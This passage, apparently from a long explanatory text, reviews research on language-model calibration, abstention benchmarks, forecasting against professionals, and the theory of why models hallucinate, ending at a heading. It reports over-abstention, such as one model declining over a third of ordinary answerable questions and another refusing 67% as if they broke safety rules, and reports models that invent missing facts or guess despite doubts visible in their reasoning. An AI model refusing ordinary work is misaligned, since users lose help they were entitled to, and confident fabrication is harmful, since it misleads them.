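### What post-training did to calibration

Early evidence on base models was encouraging. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. It also tested two kinds of self-assessment. In one, the model wrote an answer, and the researchers then asked it whether the answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the token "True". In the other, they trained the model to estimate, before it answered, the probability that it knew the answer. This trained estimate partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but it was less well calibrated on them.

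Pretraining gives a reason to expect good calibration because it rewards accurate probabilities. If a context has only two possible next tokens and one of them follows 70% of the time, a model that assigns that token probability p has an average penalty of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

Reinforcement learning that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one does not train a model to match its probabilities to its accuracy. If the first of two possible answers is right 70% of the time and the model chooses it with probability p, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. The model learns to pick the more likely answer every time, and its token probabilities no longer reflect the 30% chance of being wrong. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI gave an expected calibration error (ECE) on part of MMLU of 0.7 percentage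 points for the base model and 7.4 after post-training.

This loss affects token probabilities most directly. In the same year, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence percentages chat models state can be better calibrated than their token probabilities, though the stated percentages are still too high when the prompt simply asks for a number.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Models' stated confidence was very poorly calibrated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Unlike *First Exam*, it is meant to be hard for people. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and nearly 1,000 contributors, describes the exam. The models gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The calibration error here is a root mean square, which squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging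 them and so gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 7.8% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.5% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50% |

These errors are so large partly because of how the organisers chose the questions. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had failed it, which resembles keeping only the 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. The figures therefore don't measure overconfidence on ordinary questions, but they do show that the models failed to recognise extremely hard questions as hard. Whatever the selection rule, a model could have given lower confidence on subjects as specialised as Palmyrene inscriptions or hummingbird tendons.

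GPT-5 was only 3.7 points more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its calibration error was 22 points lower. Most of that reduction must have come from the confidence it stated rather than from additional right answers, though it was still far too confident.

### Calibration in 2026 models

ffrench-Constant and colleagues avoided selecting questions that models fail. They wrote 200 private multiple-choice questions in four groups and put them to 15 models three times each. The groups were spatial puzzles, precise calculations, exact words from well-known books, and facts that a model can't know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The best Brier score was 0.103, which Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro shared. A volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, scored 0.367.

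The good scores owe something to the mix of questions. The volunteer got 88% of the calculations right, 92% of the spatial puzzles, 56% of the book questions and 28% of the unknowable ones. Someone with those results who stated 88% for every calculation, 92% for every spatial puzzle and so on would have a Brier score of 0.157, compared with 0.224 for stating the overall average each time. Recognising the type of question therefore accounts for much of the achievement, but the volunteer and the best models did better than that. (The four percentages average 66%, not the 70.5% that the paper gives as the volunteer's accuracy, so one of the figures is wrong.)

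Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random with 25% confidence. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite this as evidence that accuracy and calibration don't always go together, but it doesn't prove that all five were badly calibrated. Model A in the example above is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24, because answers that are right 60% of the time are harder to predict than guesses that are right 25% of the time. A calibrated model can't score above 0.25, however, and Flash-Lite's score is well above that.

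GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort. Some of the improvement may come from more correct answers rather than better self-knowledge, since both improve the Brier score. OpenAI's copyright policy also affected GPT-5's score, because OpenAI's models often refused to quote from books and the researchers scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%.

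Calibration varied between the four groups of questions. Flash-Lite was severely overconfident about spatial puzzles and words from books but slightly underconfident on unknowable facts, so lowering all of its percentages by the same amount would not correct its calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in every group. On the unknowable questions, the strongest models stated 25% but were right more often than that, presumably because some options were more plausible. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* cites earlier evidence that self-assessment gets worse on material unlike the training data. The *ConfidenceBench* results fit that pattern for the weaker model but show little sign of it for the best one, which tended to be underconfident. Both top models are now several versions old.

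### Forecasting without the answer in memory

On most benchmarks, a model may be confident and right because it saw the question in training. Forecasting rules this out, because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its probability. Tests on past events are weaker unless the events happened after the model's training cutoff.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved yes-or-no questions from the betting site Polymarket, giving them only the question and no search. About half of the events had ended before 2025 and the rest after June 2025. On the later events, Claude Opus 4.1 had a Brier score of 0.183 and Opus 4.6 had 0.192 (lower is better). Always stating the overall share of "yes" outcomes would have scored 0.216, only slightly worse than these two models. The small model Qwen 7B did worse than that constant forecast, at 0.234.

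The paper describes the later events as beyond the training data of all four Claude models, but Sonnet 4.6's cutoff was January 2026, and at least 480 of its 1,152 questions about those events had resolved by then. It still scored only 0.189, so it had evidently memorized few of the outcomes. The Opus results are almost free of this problem.

Li and colleagues also break down Opus's score using Murphy's formula. The reliability penalty fell from 0.023 on the earlier events to 0.012 on the later ones, which means the typical gap between forecast and frequency shrank from about 15 points to about 11. Resolution also fell, from 0.048 to 0.034. Opus therefore seems to have become more like model A on events it could not have seen, better calibrated but less able to tell which events would happen. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither change is certain. The Claude models' errors also became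 more alike, with their average correlation rising from 0.53 to 0.75, which suggests that the models defaulted to similar cautious forecasts.

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested leading models on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the models were systematically overconfident, and most did worse than a forecast that gives every question the same probability. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports that leading agents made similar predictions about the tournament's matches and couldn't beat the betting market, but differed sharply in calibration. Presumably they often picked the same winners with different levels of confidence.

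### Bots against professional forecasters

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs FutureEval, a live tournament in which bots built on language models compete with people. The bots can search for news and combine several forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares the ten best bots with ten professionals whom Metaculus selected for their track records. The professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference that is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935).

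On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is 100 × ln(b / h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bots and the humans gave to what happened. A score of −0.26 means the bots' probability was typically about 0.3% lower than the humans' in relative terms. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03, which means their probability was typically about 18% lower. By spring 2026 their score had improved to −1.25, and the small change since then could be due to chance.

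Either team could still be moderately better than the other, because the p-value reported for the summer result implies a margin of error of roughly six points either way. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depends on selecting the best bots.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion on a different benchmark. But the superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) made their forecasts in 2024, and many of the confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for parity is better than the evidence that AI is ahead.

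The FutureEval score combines calibration and discrimination, so the bots could tie with the professionals on points and still be less well calibrated. But the tie limits how overconfident they can be. Suppose the professionals give 90% to events that happen 90% of the time, and the bots give them 99%. Relative to the professionals, the bots gain 9.5 points when an event happens and lose 230 when it doesn't, an average loss of about 14 points per question. The best bots can't have made errors of that size on most questions unless they were also much better than the professionals at discrimination.

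This is good evidence about the team forecast, which on yes-or-no questions is the median of ten bots' probabilities. The median removes any single bot's extreme forecast, so the individual bots may be more overconfident than the team. The models in Li and colleagues' test had neither the news nor other forecasts to correct their estimates, and the same is largely true of a chatbot asked for one quick percentage.

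## Knowing when not to answer

A user who reads "9.40, 20% confident" still has to decide whether to go to the station. A model can take over part of that decision by abstaining, or declining to give a definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly, to include saying "I don't know", naming the missing information, or answering only part of the question.

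### Five reasons to abstain

The couple planning their trip to the lakes could ask at least five kinds of question that a model shouldn't simply answer.

| Reason | Example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | When does the replacement bus leave? | Look it up, or say where the timetable is |
| Nobody knows | Will it rain on our second day there next August? | Describe the usual August weather |
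| The question is underspecified | How much is the boat trip? (There are several.) | Ask which one |
| The premise is false | Which valley train should we take in May? | Point out that the line is closed until June |
| The thing doesn't exist | When does the hotel on the island serve breakfast? (There is no such hotel.) | Say that there seems to be no such hotel |

The categories overlap, since a question about an imaginary hotel also has a false premise. Kirichenko and colleagues add subjective questions and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. They also distinguish missing context from unclear intent. In one of their examples of missing context, a dog's prescription is 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight.

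Only the first reason depends on the model's knowledge. A model with better knowledge could give the bus time, but no amount of knowledge would let it give the dog's weight.

### Doubt about the answer and doubt about the question

A model may be uncertain whether its answer is right and, separately, whether the question has an answer. Many systems use a single confidence score for both and abstain when it is low. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested how well this works for five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, using SelfAware, a collection of answerable and unanswerable questions.

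Wagner trained simple classifiers on the token probabilities of each answer and, separately, on the model's internal activity just before it began to answer. The token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. But they barely distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions (0.54 to 0.67), whereas the internal activity did so almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.99).

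Much of that near-perfect result comes from the wording of the questions. A classifier that used only the words of each question, without any language model, reached 0.87. Wagner therefore repeated the test on CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rest on a false premise. The words-only classifier reached just 0.59 there. The classifiers that used internal activity fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, and those that used token probabilities were close to chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. The models were about as confident when answering questions with a false premise as when answering sound ones.

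Telling a model to check the premise first didn't solve this. The model then disputed both sound and false premises, with a false-challenge rate of 57%. When Wagner gave that instruction only for questions flagged as suspicious based on the model's internal activity, the share of justified challenges tripled. The models tested were small, and nobody outside the companies that make GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can run the same test on those models' internal activity.

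### Two scores for missing knowledge

The best current figures cover only the first reason in the table, where the fact exists but the model may not know it. They come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version of its test, which has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each has one short answer. The models have no tools, and the prompt tells them that it is better to abstain than to be wrong. A grading model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstentions (a), which produce two scores:

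net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to the rest.

In late 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference between the two means that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate was 12/21, or about 57%. (The published scores are whole numbers, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 51% to 63%.)

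Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, so it answered at most about 4% of all questions incorrectly, a third of Fable's share. But it must also have answered far fewer correctly than Fable. Fable 5.2 has the three highest net scores, at different effort settings, and the third is 64. Carbon's net score is therefore at most 64, which, with a 4% hallucination rate, means its accuracy was at most about 65%.

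Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose Carbon's accuracy is the full 65%, which would make 1.4% of its answers wrong. Per hundred questions, it would then give 14 fewer right answers than Fable and 10.6 fewer wrong ones. That makes Carbon the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If Carbon's accuracy is only 50%, the harm would have to be more than 2.9 times the good. Someone collecting ideas for a pub quiz would probably choose Fable, while someone checking drug interactions without a reference book might prefer Carbon.

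Either score can mislead on its own. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, but it is a tiny model that presumably knows few of the answers and abstains on most questions. A model that answered 30% of questions correctly, answered 35% incorrectly and abstained on 35% would have a hallucination rate of 50%, lower than Fable's, despite giving nearly three times as many wrong answers as Fable. A model that abstained on every question would have a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

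### More knowledge, but not more caution

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributes Anthropic's lead at that time to low hallucination rates and the strong positions of OpenAI and xAI to higher accuracy. Later scores aren't directly comparable because the questions changed in version 1.1, from October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, this version has 3,000 questions and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower on it.

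A fairer comparison uses Claude Fable 5.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) tested on the original version in September. The incorrect shares in the table and the net scores of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Fable 5.1 are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Version | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | Original | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 |
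| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | Original | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | Original | 36% | 31% | 48% | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Original | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (late 2026) | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

From Claude 4.1 Opus to Fable 5.1, accuracy nearly doubled while the hallucination rate rose from 48% to 73%. The leading score improved because the newer model had more knowledge, even though it was less likely to abstain when it lacked the answer. Both rates also rose between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, accuracy from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate from 63.6% to 72.6%. This meant about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions, so the net score didn't change.

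Fable 5.2's lower hallucination rate is probably a real improvement, because dropping easy questions removes mostly right answers, which aren't used to calculate it. But the change halved the number of questions, so the comparison is still rough.

### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko and colleagues cover the other reasons to abstain much better. They combined 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and made some of the questions by deleting the information before the final question in mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and measured how often each abstained when it should. A small Llama model judged whether each response counted as abstention, and was right on 88% of the responses that people checked.

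How often models abstained depended on the type of question. They almost always abstained on one set of questions that nobody can answer, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Size made little difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion weights.

Most surprisingly, Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing information. Allowing s1.1 more reasoning raised its accuracy on answerable questions but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. For o1, more reasoning effort had mixed effects.

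Another comparison suggests that the type of training is the cause. Tülu 3 is an open model, and copies from the end of each post-training stage are public. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, then got worse after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In that stage every question has a right answer, so abstaining never earns a reward.

The models' written reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognise when a problem has no solution but still don't abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues may have made this worse by cutting off the reasoning after 4,000 tokens and forcing a final answer, which could push an undecided model into giving one. Both kinds of model did better when the system prompt (standing instructions that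 the model receives before the question) listed the situations in which to abstain, and they didn't abstain much more often when they shouldn't.

Newer models don't all show the effect. On short factual questions in *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more with written reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, while DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend. Gemini 4 Carbon had its 4% hallucination rate at medium reasoning effort, so a model can reason in writing and still abstain often. Fable 5.1, however, gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The outcome seems to depend on how each company trains its models. These newer results are about facts the models don't know, and most come from tests with a prompt that invites abstention, so they don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 would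 notice that the dog's weight is missing.

### Terms and events that don't exist

Invented concepts make abstention easier to grade, because nobody has to establish the right answer. In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated 62,411 of them, including "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real names. They kept a name only if it never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They asked 23 models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when and where it originated or took place, and counted every response that didn't abstain as a hallucination. The table shows hallucination rates for a subset of invented technical terms.

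| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low effort | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, medium effort | 2.4% | 41.0% | 30.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.5% | 40.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8% | 37.0% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3% | 41.6% | 14.1% |

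Gemini 3.6 Flash accepted only 6% of the terms as real when asked directly, but it explained 42% of them when asked what they meant. Asking for a meaning implies that the term exists, and the model often answered as if it did. Newer and larger models weren't always more cautious. Gemini 3.6 Flash did worse than Gemini 3.5 Flash on most types of question, and Llama with 70 billion weights explained 51% of the terms, about twice as many as the version with 8 billion.

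The meaning column probably overstates how much the models made up. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug, so a doctor who had never heard the phrase would reasonably take it to mean a skin inflammation that the drug causes. A date can't be worked out from the words in this way, which makes the last column better evidence of fabrication. By that measure Gemini 3.6 Flash invented something for about one term in seven. (The lower rates for GPT-OSS at medium effort are uncertain too, because they leave out responses that hit the length limit before reaching an answer.)

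Even a response that abstains can contain fabrications. Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that the Delta Air train crash had happened, but falsely added that a train derailment near Atlanta's airport had grounded a Delta plane in 2017. Jung and Gonen checked 64 abstaining responses by hand and found false information in 11 of them.

Few users ask about invented concepts such as entermolecule chemistry, but many ask about real, obscure things. Models that abstained often on invented concepts also tended to abstain on rare ones, with a correlation of 0.78 across models and question types. The two abstention rates can still differ. When Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and research papers, some fabricated and some real but little known, models abstained more often on the fabricated ones. They attribute this to the few traces an obscure painting leaves in the training data, which are enough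 to make a guess seem worthwhile.

### What web search fixes

Search should help with such obscure facts. Fan and colleagues' main experiment measures how much it helps in conversations that start from 950 questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The tested model has to cite a source for its factual claims, except in programming. A judging system looks for the source, reads the full text where possible, and checks whether it exists and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions or settings that don't exist, and marks the whole response rather than each claim.

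| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Claude's average but didn't help everywhere. GPT-5.2 did slightly worse with it on legal questions, and Claude did slightly worse on programming.

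Search reduces invented sources more than it reduces other errors. On research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28.1% to 6.4%. Claims that the cited source didn't support remained common, at 29.5% for Claude and 51.6% for GPT-5.2. One model cited a real paper about a set of factual questions and wrote that they cover time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper emphasises that the answers shouldn't change over time. A model can get the reference right from the title and summary in a search result, but it has to read the paper to check such a detail. Many papers are PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results.

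These rates also count true claims with garbled citations as failures, so they are not the share of false statements. A model without search has to cite from memory, which makes its figures look especially bad. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human readers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the readers agreed with each other on 92.5%. Both models are about a year old, and their successors may do better.

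Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the faulty references in a first answer reappeared in later answers, which resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found in long sums.

Jung and Gonen noticed that when a question involves an invented concept, search often leads a model to abstain because it finds nothing. They also point out that some organisations can't allow searches, for privacy or security reasons, and that errors often matter most in these organisations. Search can correct an outdated premise, as with the valley line, but it can't find the dog's weight or determine next August's weather, so a model with a search tool still has to recognise an unanswerable question.

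### Giveaway wording and contamination

A model could also seem to know its limits because of how a benchmark's questions are written. In *Know2Guess*, Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked their own benchmark for this problem. It has 960 answerable questions from public datasets and 240 unanswerable ones generated from templates, such as who created the "Northern Survey" mural for the town hall of Alderport, an invented place. A simple classifier using only the questions' words and letter patterns distinguished the unanswerable ones from the rest with an AUROC of 0.98, partly through words such as "observatory" and "festival". A language model might use the same cues, so abstaining on these questions doesn't prove that it knows what it doesn't know.

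Contamination could distort the other half of the test. If a model saw the public questions in training, it could answer them from memory and abstain on everything unfamiliar, which would look like good judgment. Meng and colleagues estimated this risk for each public question from features such as its phrasing and how well known its subject is. They then compared accuracy on high-risk and low-risk questions of the same kind. They could match only ten questions per group exactly, so a single question changes a group's accuracy by ten points. Accuracy on the high-risk group was ten points higher for two models, ten points lower for two others and equal for a fifth.

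Looser matching gave larger groups but no clearer answer. For Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the gap was 9 points with groups matched by subject and 42 points with groups matched by question type. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether contamination affected the scores, and the risk labels are only guesses about what was in the training data.

### The cost of abstaining too often

Know2Guess is more informative about over-abstention, which is declining to answer a question the model could and should have answered. The table shows four of the nine open models Meng and colleagues tested.

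| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.3% | 92.5% | 5.7% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 44.2% | 93.9% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3% | 100% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.4% | 11.3% | 0.1% |

Qwen3-8B declined to answer every unanswerable question, but it also declined more than a third of the ordinary ones, such as where Enrico Fermi built the first nuclear reactor or which blood vessels carry blood away from the heart. The user then has to look elsewhere for something the model may have known, and after enough of these responses will probably stop asking. Similarly, in PhantomBench, the models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

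How much caution is worthwhile depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. A shorter version of the instructions raised Llama-3-8B's abstention on unanswerable questions from 11.3% to 72.8% and lowered its accuracy on answerable ones from 41.4% to 37.5%. If 200 of every 1,000 questions are unanswerable, as in this benchmark, the model abstains correctly 123 more times and loses 31 right answers. If only 20 are unanswerable, it gains 12 correct abstentions and loses 38 right answers. The change may still be worthwhile in the second case, since the model would presumably also avoid some wrong answers to answerable questions, but it is much less attractive than you would expect from the benchmark score.

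A benchmark should therefore include answerable questions and report unnecessary abstentions separately. Policy refusals also need their own category, because they don't show whether a model knows its limits. Qwen2.5-1.5B, another model in the same study, refused 67% of the questions as if they broke a safety rule.

Any single score also depends on how much credit abstaining earns. Meng and colleagues give equal credit for a right answer and a justified abstention, so a model that always abstained would score 20%, which is higher than the scores of three of the nine models. Artificial Analysis uses a different formula to include AA-Omniscience in its overall index of model ability. Accuracy earns up to 10 points and a low hallucination rate up to 5, so a model that never answered would get a third of the points. Under this formula, Fable 5.2 gets about 10 of the 15 points, and Gemini 4 Carbon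 would overtake it with any accuracy above about 52%, although Fable has the higher net score. Publishing the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would let readers choose their own weights.

Even those shares don't measure how useful each abstention is. A model could respond to the dog's owner with "I don't know", or explain that the dose is 5 mg per kilogram of body weight, so 50 mg for a 10 kg dog, and ask what the dog weighs. Kirichenko and colleagues count both as abstention, but the owner can work out the dose only from the second response.

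## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

Many models guess instead of giving either of these responses when they can't answer a question. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) describe asking three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and getting three wrong answers. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

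The *Nature* article explains such guesses in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts, even if its training text contains no errors. Later training could correct this, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, and guessing raises accuracy.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues first compare writing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is true. They prove that a pretrained model that is bad at judging must also make many errors when it writes.

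Let V be the set of valid texts that a model might plausibly write, and E the set of plausible texts that contain an error. All the training text comes from V. The model's error rate, err, is the probability that a text sampled from it is in E.

In the judging task, half of the examples come from the same source as the training text, and the other half are random picks from E. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting a text as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E. If err_iiv is the share of examples that it misjudges (iiv stands for "is it valid"), then

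err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

In words, the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in judging. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it accepts and how often those texts occur in the source of the training data.

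The factor of two comes from the make-up of the judging test. Each false text is 1/(2|E|) of the test, but if the model accepts it, the model also writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its share of the test. Now suppose the model wrongly rejects true texts that make up 30% of the source, and so 15% of the test. If δ is zero, the texts it rejects also make up 30% of its own output. The true ones among them account for at most |V|/|E| of the output, so nearly all of the 30% is errors.

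Suppose the birthdays of 100 people never appear in the training data. There are 100 true statements about their birthdays and 36,400 false ones. A model with no information spreads its probability evenly, so each statement gets 1/36,500, just below the threshold of 1/36,400. The model therefore rejects every statement and misjudges the true ones, which make up half the test. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 50% − 100/36,400, or 99.7%. The actual rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

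Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much total probability, scaling down their probabilities would reduce the training penalty, so training should remove the gap. This kind of calibration concerns the probabilities of whole texts, not the confidence a model states in an answer.

### Facts that appear only once

The second theorem covers arbitrary facts, where the answer to one question reveals nothing about the answer to another. Each question has one correct answer, and "I don't know" also counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With a probability of at least 99%,

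err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, or 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The approximation needs a lot of data. With a million examples and δ at zero, the formula guarantees only about 8%, and with a billion it guarantees about 19%.

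The reasoning goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing. If one training example is removed at random, the person it describes is missing from the remaining data exactly when that person appeared only once, which happens 20% of the time. Roughly 20% of new questions from the same source should therefore be about people the model has never seen. The errors the theorem guarantees are on these unseen people, and the people who appear once are used only to estimate how many of them there are.

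Several of the assumptions make the model's task easier: the training text has no errors, each fact has only one wording, and users ask the same mix of questions as the training data. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors where these assumptions fail. Two other assumptions are essential: the model must be calibrated in the sense of δ, and the facts must have no pattern. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts such arbitrary facts with systematic ones, whose truth follows from rules. For example, a model can get 17 + 38 right even if that sum isn't in its training data.

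The singleton rate also doesn't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references, even though books and papers usually appear in many places online. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Another example is miscounting the letters in a word, because counting them is hard for a model that receives tokens instead of letters.

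In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the link between hallucination and facts that appear only once in the training data. They trained very simple models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the theory because its lower bound on the hallucination rate subtracts miscalibration, which also rose.

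They then fine-tuned small transformers on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-Small less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by roughly 40%, without harming its accuracy. But in two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucinations, and only early repetition reduced them by 8% to 10%. The theorem sets a minimum error rate for a given amount of miscalibration, so it can't predict which kinds of miscalibration will help.

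### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) presents an earlier version of the result, which depends on the model being calibrated. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" never hallucinates. If only 5% of the answers in the training data are "I don't know", this model's δ is 95 percentage points, which is too large for the theorem to guarantee any errors.

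Post-training can teach a model to abstain when it lacks a fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A model that abstains in this way cannot be calibrated in the sense of δ, because it abstains more often than its training text did, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

### Why guessing wins on most benchmarks

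Right-or-wrong scoring gives an abstention zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365. Any guess that could be right has an expected score above zero, so abstaining never maximizes a model's expected score.

Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older model ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini ranked higher, with 21.8% correct against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its extra guesses added about 6 points of right answers and 56 points of wrong ones, so it had mostly abstained on questions it would have answered incorrectly.

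Kalai and colleagues also examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave essentially no credit for "I don't know", including MMLU-Pro, the programming benchmark SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. The tenth, WildBench, grades responses to real chat requests on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

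The survey supports the claim that popular benchmarks reward guessing, but it slightly overstates how uniform the problem is. Abstention matters less on SWE-bench, which tests software repair, than on a test of facts. Artificial Analysis' overall index also now gives credit for a low hallucination rate.

### Stating the penalty in the question

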